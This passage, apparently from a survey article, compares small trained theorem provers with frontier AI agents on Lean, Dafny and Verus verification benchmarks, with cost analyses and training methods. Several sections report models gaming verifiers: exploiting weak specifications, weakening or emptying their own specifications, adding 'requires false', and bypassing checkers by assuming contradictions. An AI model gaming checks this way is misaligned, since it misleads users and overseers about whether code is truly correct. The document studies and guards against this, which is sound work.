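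The ranking of the baselines alone resembles the old one in mathematics, with the specialized provers slightly ahead. The *Goedel-Code-Prover* project page gives overall rates of 21.8% (93 tasks) for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 21.5% (92 tasks) for Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 79 tasks, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 again did almost no better than the much smaller Goedel-Prover-V2-32B.

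Some of the tasks were impossible. Quickcheck refuted 23 theorems on VERINA, 10 on CLEVER and 14 on AlgoVeri, even though the researchers had reviewed the CLEVER and AlgoVeri programs. Harmonic's Aristotle also disproved 23 theorems on VERINA. Without the refuted theorems, Goedel-Code-Prover proved 130 of 166 on VERINA (78%) and 265 of 380 overall (70%). The faulty tasks affected every system, so they don't explain Goedel-Code-Prover's lead.

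Differences in computation could explain part of the result. Each baseline had 128 independent attempts per task. BFS-Prover explored each proof step by step, while the others wrote complete proofs without seeing any errors. Goedel-Code-Prover had 32 runs of up to 30 minutes each. At the nominal limits, one run can make 128 model calls to split goals and 32 × 128 to prove lemmas, or 4,224. All 32 runs could therefore make about 135,000 calls, over a thousand times as many as a one-shot baseline. The time limit probably stops most runs well before that, and each call may be shorter than a one-shot proof, but the amount of computation clearly differs a great deal. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and don't attribute the result to model size.

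Extra attempts alone wouldn't have closed the gap. BFS-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 levelled off well before 1,024 attempts on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues didn't test whether these provers would do better inside the new search.

### Separating the search from the training

The researchers did run general models inside the search, which helps to show how much of the gain comes from training. One model can split the theorem and another can prove the lemmas, so they tried several combinations on VERINA:

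| Splits the theorem | Writes the proofs | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| none | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| trained 8B model | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | trained 8B model | 59.2% |
| trained 8B model | trained 8B model | 68.8% |
| none | GPT-OSS-120B | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% |

The search made the larger difference. It raised Gemini-3-Flash from 19.6% to 54.4% with no training, though some of that gain may be due to GPT-5.2-Pro, which was added at the same time. The search also more than doubled the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open general model from OpenAI, with no second model involved. That gain combines the effects of splitting the theorem and of using Lean's error messages, which were available only with the search.

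Replacing both frontier models with the trained one added another 14.4 points, or 27 tasks. If the runs had equal budgets, this gain is too large to be chance. Surprisingly, the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the kind of models that produced its examples. This is likely because the frontier models made many mistakes while generating the data, but the small model trained only on splits and proofs that passed the checks.

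Replacing one model at a time had less effect. The trained model proved 7 more tasks than GPT-5.2-Pro when it only split theorems, and 9 more than Gemini-3-Flash when it only proved lemmas. These small gains could be noise, but they are also evidence against the first of Li and colleagues' reasons. If frontier models couldn't plan program proofs for lack of written examples, a model trained to split program theorems should have beaten GPT-5.2-Pro by more. GPT-5.2-Pro evidently split the theorems well enough for a fast general model to prove over half of VERINA.

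Most of the training gain came from imitation. The model proved 66.1% of VERINA before reinforcement learning and 68.8% afterwards, a difference of five tasks. The improvement ranged from 1.1 to 3.2 points across all budgets, but these results come from a single training run.

The table compares the trained model only with larger, different models. The researchers didn't run the original Qwen3-8B in the same search, so the effect of the training is unknown. It is probably large, since an 8B model without this training would be unlikely to match GPT-OSS-120B.

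The 68.8% result also depends on many runs. The trained model proved 29.1% of tasks with one run per task and 46.0% with ten. Its single-run result was still slightly better than the 24.3% that the best mathematical prover reached with 128 attempts, but well below what frontier agents have achieved in one to three attempts.

### Compared with frontier agents

None of the general models in Li and colleagues' main comparison ran as agents, but several agents have attempted the same benchmarks. The table gives the number of tasks proved, or for EasyProver the number proved or refuted:

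| System | VERINA | CLEVER | AlgoVeri | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Code-Prover-8B | 130 of 189 | 87 of 161 | 48 of 77 | 32 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 136 of 183 | – | – | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | – | 104 of 161 | – | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | – | 105 of 161 | – | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 agent | – | 77 of 161 | – | 1 |
| EasyProver, Claude Fable 5 | 189 of 189 | 113 of 143 | 77 of 77 | 1 |

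On VERINA, Goedel-Code-Prover came close to Claude Code with Opus 4.5, a frontier general model from late 2025. The conditions differed, because Sosso and colleagues had removed six faulty tasks and gave Claude Code far fewer attempts. But no mathematical prover of this size has scored nearly as high in the experiments covered so far, so with the right training and search, an 8-billion-parameter model can become competitive.

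EasyProver did considerably better with a newer model. A fair comparison with Goedel-Code-Prover counts refutations for both. On that count, Goedel-Code-Prover proved or refuted 153 tasks on VERINA (81%), 97 on CLEVER (60%) and 62 on AlgoVeri (81%), while EasyProver settled 100%, 79% and 100%. A single EasyProver attempt can involve hundreds of agents, so the "1" in the table doesn't mean it used little compute.

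Results on CLEVER are harder to compare because the agents in the audit wrote their own programs and could fit them to a faulty specification, while Goedel-Code-Prover had to work with programs written by GPT-5.2. The audit's three agents together certified 109 of the 161 programs. If roughly that many tasks are possible, Goedel-Code-Prover's 87 is a respectable result for a small model, and it is more than Kimi K2.5 managed in its one attempt. It is hard to say much more because nobody has reported Goedel-Code-Prover's results on only the entries with sound specifications.

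EasyProver's 143 CLEVER tasks are a third variation, and their programs may also differ from those in the other two tests.

In these results, Goedel-Code-Prover outperformed frontier models only when they wrote proofs without feedback. When they worked as agents, it roughly matched one from late 2025 and fell behind those from 2026. A small model could still be the better choice if it cost much less per task proved.

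### The cost of a solved task

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a simple measure for such comparisons:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a success takes four attempts and costs $4 on average. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the user can tell which ones succeed, which Lean checks automatically. The cost is infinite for a task that a model never solves.

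Erol and colleagues define the measure for a single problem, and it can mislead when applied to a benchmark's average success rate. Goedel-Code-Prover's 29.1% success rate with one run implies about 3.4 runs per solved task. But if every VERINA task had a 29.1% chance of success, ten runs would prove 97% of them. Ten runs actually proved 46.0%, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are nearly or completely out of reach.

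Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, works out the effect of such differences. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success per attempt and half have a 10% chance. One attempt at each task solves half of them, which is two attempts per solved task. Nine out of ten failures are then hard tasks. Retrying the failures raises the total solved to 59%, with an average of 1.5 attempts per task, or about 2.5 per solved task. Each additional solution takes 0.5/0.09, or about 5.6 attempts. If all tasks had a 50% chance instead, retrying the failures would raise the total to 75%, still at two attempts per solved task.

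Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a GPT-5 coding agent on 500 real software bugs. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of bugs fixed from 59.7% to 70.0% and the average cost per fix from $0.70 to $1.32. The bugs that only the fourth attempt fixed cost about $10 each.

The same calculation works for Goedel-Code-Prover if we assume that every run uses the same amount of compute and the system stops once it has a proof. Linear interpolation between the published success rates for 1, 10, 20 and 32 runs gives an average of about 16 runs per VERINA task, or 23 per solved task. After the first run, each additional solved task takes about 38 more runs. These are rough estimates, but they show how much more compute it takes to solve 68.8% of tasks with up to 32 runs than 29.1% with one.

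A cost comparison can also mislead if it leaves out failed attempts. The prover paper *h1* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that finds a proof for $1 with probability 0.8, finds one for $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after spending $100. Its successful attempts cost $12 on average, but all attempts average $20.80, and dividing that by the success rate of 0.9 gives about $23 per proof. Ganguly and colleagues publish EasyProver's costs on NTP4VC only for the conditions it settled. This omission makes little difference because EasyProver failed on only 3 of 600 conditions, but it would matter for a small model that fails often.

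A fair comparison therefore requires both systems to attempt the same theorems about the same programs. For each task, the evaluators should record the result and the cost of every attempt, including failed attempts and the computing cost of running Lean. They can then compare the systems' costs at the same overall success rate, or compare the cost of each extra proof. Otherwise a system that solves only easy tasks will look cheap. Li and colleagues say they don't have comparable records of tokens, API charges or GPU time, so nobody can make this comparison for Goedel-Code-Prover yet.

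In the CLEVER audit, Sosso and colleagues report dollar costs for only one frontier agent, Claude Opus 4.6, because their GPT-5.4 setup didn't record them and Kimi ran on a local cluster. Writing a specification or a program cost a median of $0.25. A proof attempt cost a median of $1.17 but a mean of $2.26, since a few slow attempts were expensive. The 2.8% that reached the one-hour limit cost about $11 each and together made up about a seventh of the total. The effect is stronger in Kimi's published token counts, with 0.3 to 1.9 million tokens used in successful attempts, depending on the task, and 17 to 20 million in failed ones.

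The formula requires the mean, not the median. Each attempt cost about $2.50 on average ($0.25 for the program and $2.26 for the proof), and Claude certified 104 of 161 programs, so each certified program cost roughly $4. This figure is approximate because the mean also covers proofs that two specifications are equivalent, and because some programs were certified against faulty specifications.

If Claude also cost $4 per solved task on VERINA, Goedel-Code-Prover would be cheaper whenever a run cost less than about 17 cents, since it needs about 23 runs per solved task. An 8-billion-parameter model might cost that little if many runs shared a GPU, but each run can last 30 minutes and uses Lean throughout. Its developers also paid for the 432,000 training examples and the training. That expense could outweigh any saving if the model were used for only a few hundred tasks, but it would add little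 to the cost of each proof over millions of proofs.

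## The same tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Nearly all the results so far come from proof assistants, mostly Lean. The SMT solver behind Dafny and Verus might help small models most, because it could supply reasoning steps they tend to get wrong. Testing this requires comparing scores across languages, but most benchmarks cover only one. Benchmarks in different languages usually also differ in their programs, specifications and the number of attempts allowed. If a model solves 60% of a Dafny set and 20% of a Lean set, the Dafny tasks may have been easier.

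### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They took these from verification benchmarks such as VERINA and CLEVER, Python exercises, the documentation of a numerical library, and their own set of algorithms for arithmetic on very large numbers. Language models translated many of the specifications from one language to another. After checks on compilation, format and quality, 10,868 tasks remained.

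The model receives a specification without an English description and writes both the program and the proof. It has five attempts, or ten on the large-number tasks, and after each failure it sees the checker's errors. All nine models in the study were general. The table gives the percentage of tasks each one solved:

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 24.6 | 10.7 |
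| GPT-5-mini | 66.9 | 16.5 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 66.1 | 30.9 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 24.1 | 10.9 |
| Grok Code | 53.0 | 15.5 | 4.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 36.2 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| At least one of the nine | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |

The Lean column leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which GPT-5 alone solved 38.0%.

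The paper's headline figures of 82%, 44% and 27% come from the last row, the union over models. The union is higher than any one model's score partly because each model solves some tasks that the others miss, and partly because it counts nine times as many attempts. But the models mostly solve the same tasks. If their failures had been independent, the union would have been above 99% in Dafny and about 49% in Lean.

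The union of the nine models' results is useful to anyone who can run them all, but it is a poor guide to any single model's performance, especially in Lean, where it is 1.5 times GPT-5's score. It can also exaggerate progress. Bursuc and colleagues' abstract describes a rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench, an older set of programs that need proof annotations, but this compares one model's score with a union. The best single model reached 89%.

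The models' ranking depends on the language. GPT-5 led in Verus and Lean but came third in Dafny, where it scored 0.8 points below GPT-5-mini, a difference well within chance. In Lean, GPT-5 solved three times as many tasks as GPT-5-mini.

### Safeguards and weak specifications

To prevent cheating, the evaluation software inserts the model's text into the original file, so the model can't edit the specification. It also rejects text that contains known ways around the checker, such as `assume` or `sorry`. In Dafny and Verus, Bursuc and colleagues marked some functions in the specifications as "ghost", so proofs can use them but running code can't. This partly prevents a model from copying the program out of the specification. They expected a model to open a comment in one gap and close it in the next, which would hide the specification in between, but none did.

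These checks don't help when the specification is weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five random successes for each language and source, and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. One Lean task from CLEVER is to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires that x is in the result exactly when x is in the input and appears once in the result. The empty list satisfies this for any input, because it contains no x and so both conditions are always false. One model returned the empty list and proved it correct. Many tasks are also nearly identical. The 62 large-number tasks are variations on 13 functions, and 49 of their Lean versions contain unfinished definitions.

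Training on weak specifications can make the problem worse. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open models on Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a set of Python exercises that the vericoding benchmark also uses. The pass rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan filtered out the vulnerable tasks, training over several turns raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

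The most serious flaw for comparing languages is that the same problem can have a weak specification in one language and a strong one in another. In one task, the program must return the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array, which is 3 for [3, 1, 4, 2, 5]. The Lean specification requires the correct length, but the Dafny and Verus specifications require only a number between zero and the array's length, so a program that always returns zero satisfies them.

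### Identical contracts in AlgoVeri

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch and built *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark without it. It has 77 textbook algorithms, each with the same precondition and postcondition in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For the longest increasing subsequence, for example, all three versions require that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer. AlgoVeri was first released in February 2026 and presented at ICML that year.

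The algorithms include sorting, heaps, red-black trees, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination. Many depend on a property of a whole data structure, which makes them harder to verify than typical programming exercises. In the maximum-flow task, for example, the model has to prove that a valid flow with the returned value exists and that no valid flow has a higher value.

Experts wrote and compared the specifications by hand. For some of the hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues also proved in Lean that each clause can be satisfied and showed that dropping any one would allow unintended behaviour. The languages still differ in difficulty even though the contracts are identical. The shared definitions are sometimes awkward in Lean, and Verus programs use fixed-size integers, as real Rust code does, while Dafny's integers have no limit.

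### One step of a proof in three languages

The paper includes solutions to a simple search problem in all three languages. Given a sorted sequence and a target, the program must return the position where the elements stop being smaller than the target. For [2, 4, 4, 7] and target 4, the answer is 1, counting from zero. The program scans the sequence from left to right and stops at the first element that isn't smaller than the target. The proof must show that every later element is also at least the target, which follows because the sequence is sorted.

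In Dafny, the model writes the loop and its invariants. Here it is in simplified form:

```dafny
r := 0;
var high := |s|;
while r < high
  invariant 0 <= r <= high <= |s|
  invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> s[i] < target
  invariant forall i :: high <= i < |s| ==> s[i] >= target
{
  if s[r] < target { r := r + 1; }
  else {
    assert forall i :: r <= i < |s| ==> s[i] >= target;
    high := r;
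  }
}
```

The `assert` line states the step about later elements, and the solver proves it without further help. In Verus the model also has to explain why it is true:

```rust
proof {
    let p: int = low as int;
    assert forall|k: int| p <= k < s.len()
        implies s[k] >= target by {
        assert(s[p] <= s[k]);
    }
}
high = low;
```

The inner assertion points the solver to the fact that the sequence is sorted. The model must also convert the position `low` from a machine integer to a mathematical one, restate in the loop invariants that the sequence is sorted, and specify which quantity decreases on each iteration. If a conversion is missing, verification fails even if the reasoning is right.

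The Lean solution replaces the loop with a recursive function that returns the position together with a proof about it. This is the proof of the same step:

```lean
intro j hj            -- hj : i ≤ j ∧ j < s.size
if e : i = j then
  rw [← e]
  exact ge            -- element i is at least the target
else
  have lt : i < j := by omega
  exact Int.le_trans ge (sorted i j ⟨lt, hj.2⟩)
```

The model has to handle the case where `j` is the stopping position separately, apply the sortedness hypothesis to the right pair of positions, and supply the name of Lean's lemma for chaining two inequalities, `Int.le_trans`. The `omega` command proves `i < j` automatically.

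### AlgoVeri's scores

In AlgoVeri the model also gets an English description that names the algorithm. After the checker accepts a solution, a language model judges whether the solution uses that algorithm and whether it cheats. The table gives the percentage of tasks that passed both the checker and this review, followed in brackets by the percentage that the checker accepted. "10 × 15" means that the model had ten runs per task, each with up to 15 rounds of repair, and needed to succeed in at least one.

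| Model | Runs × rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 42.9 (49.4) | 11.7 (14.3) | 11.7 (23.4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 40.3 (55.8) | 24.7 (26.0) | 7.8 (9.1) |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 30.5 (41.6) | 6.5 (7.8) | 5.2 (5.2) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 × 15 | 18.3 (25.3) | 9.1 (9.5) | 3.8 (3.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 × 15 | 29.9 (32.5) | 13.0 (13.0) | 6.5 (6.5) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 1 × 15 | 17.3 (23.8) | 6.5 (7.7) | 3.5 (3.6) |
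| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 33.8 (35.1) | 10.4 (11.7) | 5.2 (5.2) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 × 15 | 13.5 (21.0) | 7.0 (7.7) | 7.0 (12.6) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 28.6 (44.2) | 10.4 (13.0) | 14.3 (26.0) |
| Devstral-2-123B | 1 × 15 | 6.1 (9.1) | 7.3 (8.1) | 3.4 (3.5) |
| Devstral-2-123B | 10 × 15 | 18.2 (33.8) | 13.0 (14.3) | 6.5 (6.5) |

The last four models in the table, from Qwen3-235B to Devstral, have open weights. None of the seven models is a specialized prover. None is known to have 32 billion parameters or fewer, though the sizes of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash aren't public.

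Dafny was the easiest language for every model except Devstral, which did slightly better in Verus with a single run. The order of the models changed again. GPT-5 mini was third in Dafny and tied for last in Verus, while GPT-OSS-120B was second to last in Dafny and third in Lean. Outside Dafny, though, most of these changes reflect differences of only one or two tasks out of 77. The clearest change is between the top two models, Gemini and Codex, which were level in Dafny but solved 19 and 9 tasks respectively in Verus, though Codex's smaller number of rounds could explain part of that gap.

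The second test rejected 12 of Gemini's 43 Dafny solutions and half of Codex's 18 Lean solutions. Some of the rejected solutions bypassed the checker, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others were correct but used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A user who only needs a correct program could accept these simpler solutions, so for that user the success rate is somewhere between the rates before and after the second test.

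Zhao and colleagues contrast their AlgoVeri results with the vericoding benchmark's 80% in Dafny and 40% in Verus, and conclude that easy tasks had inflated the earlier scores. Part of the contrast arises because the vericoding figures count tasks solved by at least one of several models, while the AlgoVeri figures are for single models. The best single model on the vericoding benchmark solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. On AlgoVeri, where solutions are also counted if the checker accepts them, the best single-run scores were 55.8%, 26.0% and 23.4%. The models tested on AlgoVeri were newer and had more rounds, so its tasks are probably harder, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

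### Repair and typical errors

Repair helped some models much more than others. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, and it also kept improving in Verus. GPT-OSS-120B gained little after the third or fourth round in any language. Zhao and colleagues then compared chains of repairs by GPT-OSS with independent attempts, keeping the total number of outputs the same. The chains did no better and were often worse. They conclude that open models should use independent attempts rather than repair, but they ran this comparison on only one open model.

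Gemini's errors also differed by language. In Dafny it fixed most of its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and could then work on the invariants. In Verus such errors persisted through all 15 rounds, probably because the code has to follow both Rust's rules and Verus's. In Lean it often cited lemmas that don't exist, and often failed to apply the real ones it found. The analysis counts syntax errors before failed proofs, so a Verus file with a syntax error may also have had logical errors.

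### Later runs

Newer models with better scaffolds have raised the scores on both benchmarks. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks, those from VERINA, the Verus collection VerifiedCogen and the large-number set. The first runs used five rounds with the models' reasoning mode switched off. The agents could reason, search Lean's library and keep their earlier attempts in view, with up to ten model calls per task. The last column divides Yao's estimate of an agent's total cost, including failures, by the number of tasks it solved:

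| Model | Five rounds, no reasoning | Agent, ten calls | Agent's cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | $0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 29.6% | $0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | $0.17 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.7% | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 19.4% | $0.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 36.6% | $0.17 |

GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks with 50 calls, while the original GPT-5 solved 22.5% of the same tasks in 2025. The vericoding benchmark's low Lean scores therefore no longer reflect what general models can do as agents. The cheaper models had lower costs partly because they solved fewer and presumably easier tasks.

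The first column is a less reliable comparison because the evaluation software reads only the first block of code in each answer. Over half of Claude Sonnet's answers contained several blocks, often a draft followed by a correction.

*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) reports solving 65 of the 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Dafny, compared with 31 for the earlier best. Its system uses several agents that build the program and its proof together and check each partial version. The 65 counts every solution the verifier accepted, but the 31 is Gemini's score after the second test. Gemini had solved 43 by the verifier alone, so the improvement is 22 tasks. Goedel-Code-Prover's 62.3% on the Lean version isn't comparable with these Dafny scores, because that model was given finished programs.

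### Does the solver help smaller models?

The vericoding benchmark has the best evidence that the gap between smaller and larger models depends on the language. GPT-5-mini solved as many tasks as GPT-5 in Dafny, about half as many in Verus and a third as many in Lean. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 69% as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro in Dafny, 41% in Verus and 6% in Lean. The gap also widens on the 172 VerifiedCogen tasks, which exist in all three languages, so the different mix of tasks in each language doesn't explain it. On those tasks, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 scored 85.5% and 86.6% in Dafny, 22.6% and 49.4% in Verus, and 4.1% and 34.9% in Lean.

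Weak specifications could still have produced part of the pattern, because any competent model can solve a trivial task and the Dafny versions may be trivial more often. The 62 large-number tasks are some evidence against this, since they were the hardest in Dafny and GPT-5-mini solved 16 of them while GPT-5 solved 12. GPT-5 may also have run out of tokens. Yao notes that the benchmark's software limits each answer to 16,384 tokens by default, and that GPT-5.5 often used them all on reasoning and returned nothing. If GPT-5 did the same, its scores are too low, but there is no obvious reason this would happen mainly in Dafny.

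Results on AlgoVeri, which uses aligned specifications, are less consistent. GPT-5 mini solved 71% as many tasks as GPT-5.3 Codex in Dafny, 56% as many in Verus and 44% as many in Lean. This is the same trend, though the two models are from different generations. The open models show the opposite trend. GPT-OSS-120B solved a third as many tasks as Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny and nearly as many in Lean, but both solved too few Lean tasks for the comparison to mean much.

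The SMT solver may not be the reason the gap narrows in Dafny. Verus also relies on one, yet GPT-5-mini fell far behind GPT-5 in Verus. Other differences could matter more: Dafny has simpler syntax and integers without size limits, and models have seen little Verus code in training. Other kinds of help can also narrow the gap. In Yao's Lean runs, GPT-5.4-mini went from solving nothing to solving 61% as many tasks as GPT-5.4 once both could reason and work as agents.

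All of this evidence comes from cheaper general models of unknown size or open models with at least 80 billion parameters. The only model in these runs known to be small is Qwen 3.6 27B, which Yao tested only in Lean, without reasoning or tools. It solved 7 of the 423 tasks, more than Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4-mini under the same conditions.

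## Small models trained for Dafny and Verus

The cross-language benchmarks tested only general models. Since 2024, several groups have trained small open models for Dafny and Verus, most of them with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether an SMT solver lets a small model compete with frontier general models.

The main obstacle to training these models is a shortage of verified programs. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) report a GitHub search that found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files. Verus has far less code. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), which introduces the VeruSyn training method, reports that only eight open-source systems have Verus proofs, with under 200,000 lines of code in total.

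### Making verified programs to learn from

A verifier helps with this shortage because it can pick out the correct proofs in a model's output. Researchers have a language model write annotated programs, then train a model on the ones that pass the verifier. The trained model writes more programs, and the cycle repeats. When a model repairs a failed program after reading the verifier's errors, the failed program, the errors and the repair together also make a training example for debugging.

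Some methods start from existing programs. SAFE (Chen et al., 2025) started with 21,000 small Rust programs from a benchmark suite and produced verified versions of about 10,000. AlphaVerus, by Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, translates 247 small Dafny programs into Rust and uses Verus's errors to improve the translations. Neither method can produce more programs than its source contains.

A model can also invent training programs. In *dafny-annotator*, Poesia, Loughridge and Amin (2024) had GPT-4o propose an idea for a program, write a simple version, add annotations and then make small changes, with Dafny checking each step. For $10 they got 699 programs with 923 distinct annotations, although Dafny could fully verify only 46 of the programs.

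VeruSyn does this on a much larger scale. It first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SAFE's data, using prompts that ask for a proof and end with the program to be proved. It then gave the model only the opening of such a prompt. The model continued the text by making up a program, then wrote the program out again with a proof. VeruSyn stopped generating programs when at least 95% of the latest 500 were near-duplicates of earlier ones.

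These programs used a narrow range of proof techniques, so Verus experts also wrote about 1,000 short examples based on the language's tutorial. The model then wrote thousands of variations on each. The team removed duplicates, ran Verus, tried once to repair the failures, and trained a new model on the results. After a second round, they had 6.9 million verified programs.

### Earning the reward with a trivial specification

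In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict can serve directly as the reward. The model earns a point when its output verifies, and training makes similar outputs more likely. But if the model also writes the specification, the easiest way to earn the point is to specify almost nothing. Take this method:

```dafny
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
  ensures y == x || y == -x
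{
  if x < 0 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

If the model must write the `ensures` lines, it can omit one or both, and the method still verifies. It can also add `requires false`, a precondition that no input meets, and then Dafny accepts any postcondition.

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of behaviour in *Re:Form*. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing Dafny code. When they rewarded only correct syntax and successful verification, more outputs verified as training went on, but the specifications got worse because the models left out clauses that were hard to prove. These models wrote the weak specifications themselves, unlike Tan's models, which exploited weak specifications that came with the tasks.

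Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If P is a precondition and Q a postcondition, Dafny has to prove two implications:

P_ref ⇒ P_new

(P_ref and Q_new) ⇒ Q_ref

The first means the new specification covers every input the reference covers. In the example, adding `requires x > 0` fails this test because the reference allows any integer. The second means the new postcondition guarantees everything the reference postcondition guarantees. A specification with only `y >= 0` fails this test because it allows y = 7 for x = 3. The program also has to verify. The postcondition `false` implies every other postcondition and would pass the second test, but Dafny rejects the method because no result can satisfy `false`.

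With this reward, the specifications stopped getting worse, but the verification rate was slightly lower. The references came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a specification that matches them may still not be what a programmer wanted.

The same problem arises when a model writes specifications for training data. Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, noticed that postconditions tended to get weaker with each round of error repair, so they check each specification against test cases. The known correct output has to satisfy the specification, and altered outputs should not. For `Abs`, a test with input −3 and output 3 would expose the specification with only `y >= 0`, because it also accepts 4. Once a specification passes, later steps may add postconditions but not remove any. As with VERINA's tests, some weak specifications can still pass.

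Bakšys and colleagues started with about 12,800 programming-contest problems that had Python solutions and produced 2,751 verified Dafny programs. They split the work on each program into separate tasks, such as writing the specification or repairing a failed proof, which gave them about 19,000 training examples.

### DafnyBench

The usual test for Dafny models is *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach et al., 2024), a set of 782 verified programs, 556 from GitHub and the rest from two smaller benchmarks. Every `assert` and `invariant` was deleted, and models had to restore enough annotations for each program to verify. They were given the code and specification, but not the locations of the deleted lines. Each model had up to ten attempts and received Dafny's errors after each failure.

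Claude 3 Opus did best with 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 59.8%. CodeLlama 7B scored 28.0%, only 1.1 percentage points above the 26.9% of programs that Dafny verifies with no annotations restored.

In September 2025, just over a year later, Bursuc and colleagues reported a rise from this score (68%) to 96%. The 96% combines the successes of several models, some of which ran on only part of the set (Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 437 programs). Claude Opus 4.1 alone scored 89.2% on all 782 programs, so the like-for-like rise is about 21 points.

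The benchmark also has flaws that especially affect high scores. Its rules forbid changing the preconditions and postconditions but not the code. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, show a case where a model changed a variable's starting value from `a+1` to `a`, so it was no longer working on the program in the task. They also found that 70 of the 782 programs didn't compile because the script that deleted the annotations had damaged them. A system that leaves the code unchanged can therefore solve at most 91% of the original files. Most of the programs were on GitHub before 2024, so contamination is also a concern. Yan and colleagues suspect it because GPT-4o did fairly well on DafnyBench but verified almost none of their own new programs.

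The table gives the main results on DafnyBench, including those from the two scaffolds, DafnyPro and AxDafny. "Trained" means trained for Dafny.

| System | Kind | Programs | Attempts | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny alone | no model | 782 | – | 26.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | small, untrained | 782 | 10 | 32.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, ATLAS data | small, trained | 782 | 1 | 55.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, ATLAS data | small, trained | 782 | 10 | 56.9% |
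| Llama 3.1 8B, dafny-annotator | small, trained | 83 | 5 search rounds | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B in DafnyPro | small, trained | 197 | 5 | 68% |
| Qwen 3 14B in DafnyPro | small, trained | 197 | 5 | 69.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | general | 782 | 10 | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | general | 782 | 10 | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | general | 782 | 1 | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 782 | 1 | 68.5% |
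| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DafnyPro | general, scaffold | 782 | 10 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort, in AxDafny | general, scaffold | 782 | 20 | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in AxDafny | general, scaffold | 782 | 20 | 92.7% |

### The trained models on Dafny

Training on ATLAS data raised the share of test programs that Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B solved from 32.4% to 56.9%. Among the programs that need annotations, the share rose from about 8% to about 41%. The training data came from programming contests and the test programs mostly from GitHub, so the gain holds on tasks from another source.

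Training also raised the score on DafnySynthesis, a set of 178 simple exercises in which the model writes a program and its specification from a description. The score rose from 15.8% to 65.8% with five attempts, but only to 58.4% when training left out the checks for weak specifications. GPT-4 scored 53.4% in 2024, but Bakšys and colleagues don't report a newer general model on this test. On DafnyBench, they list Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 32 points higher than their model.

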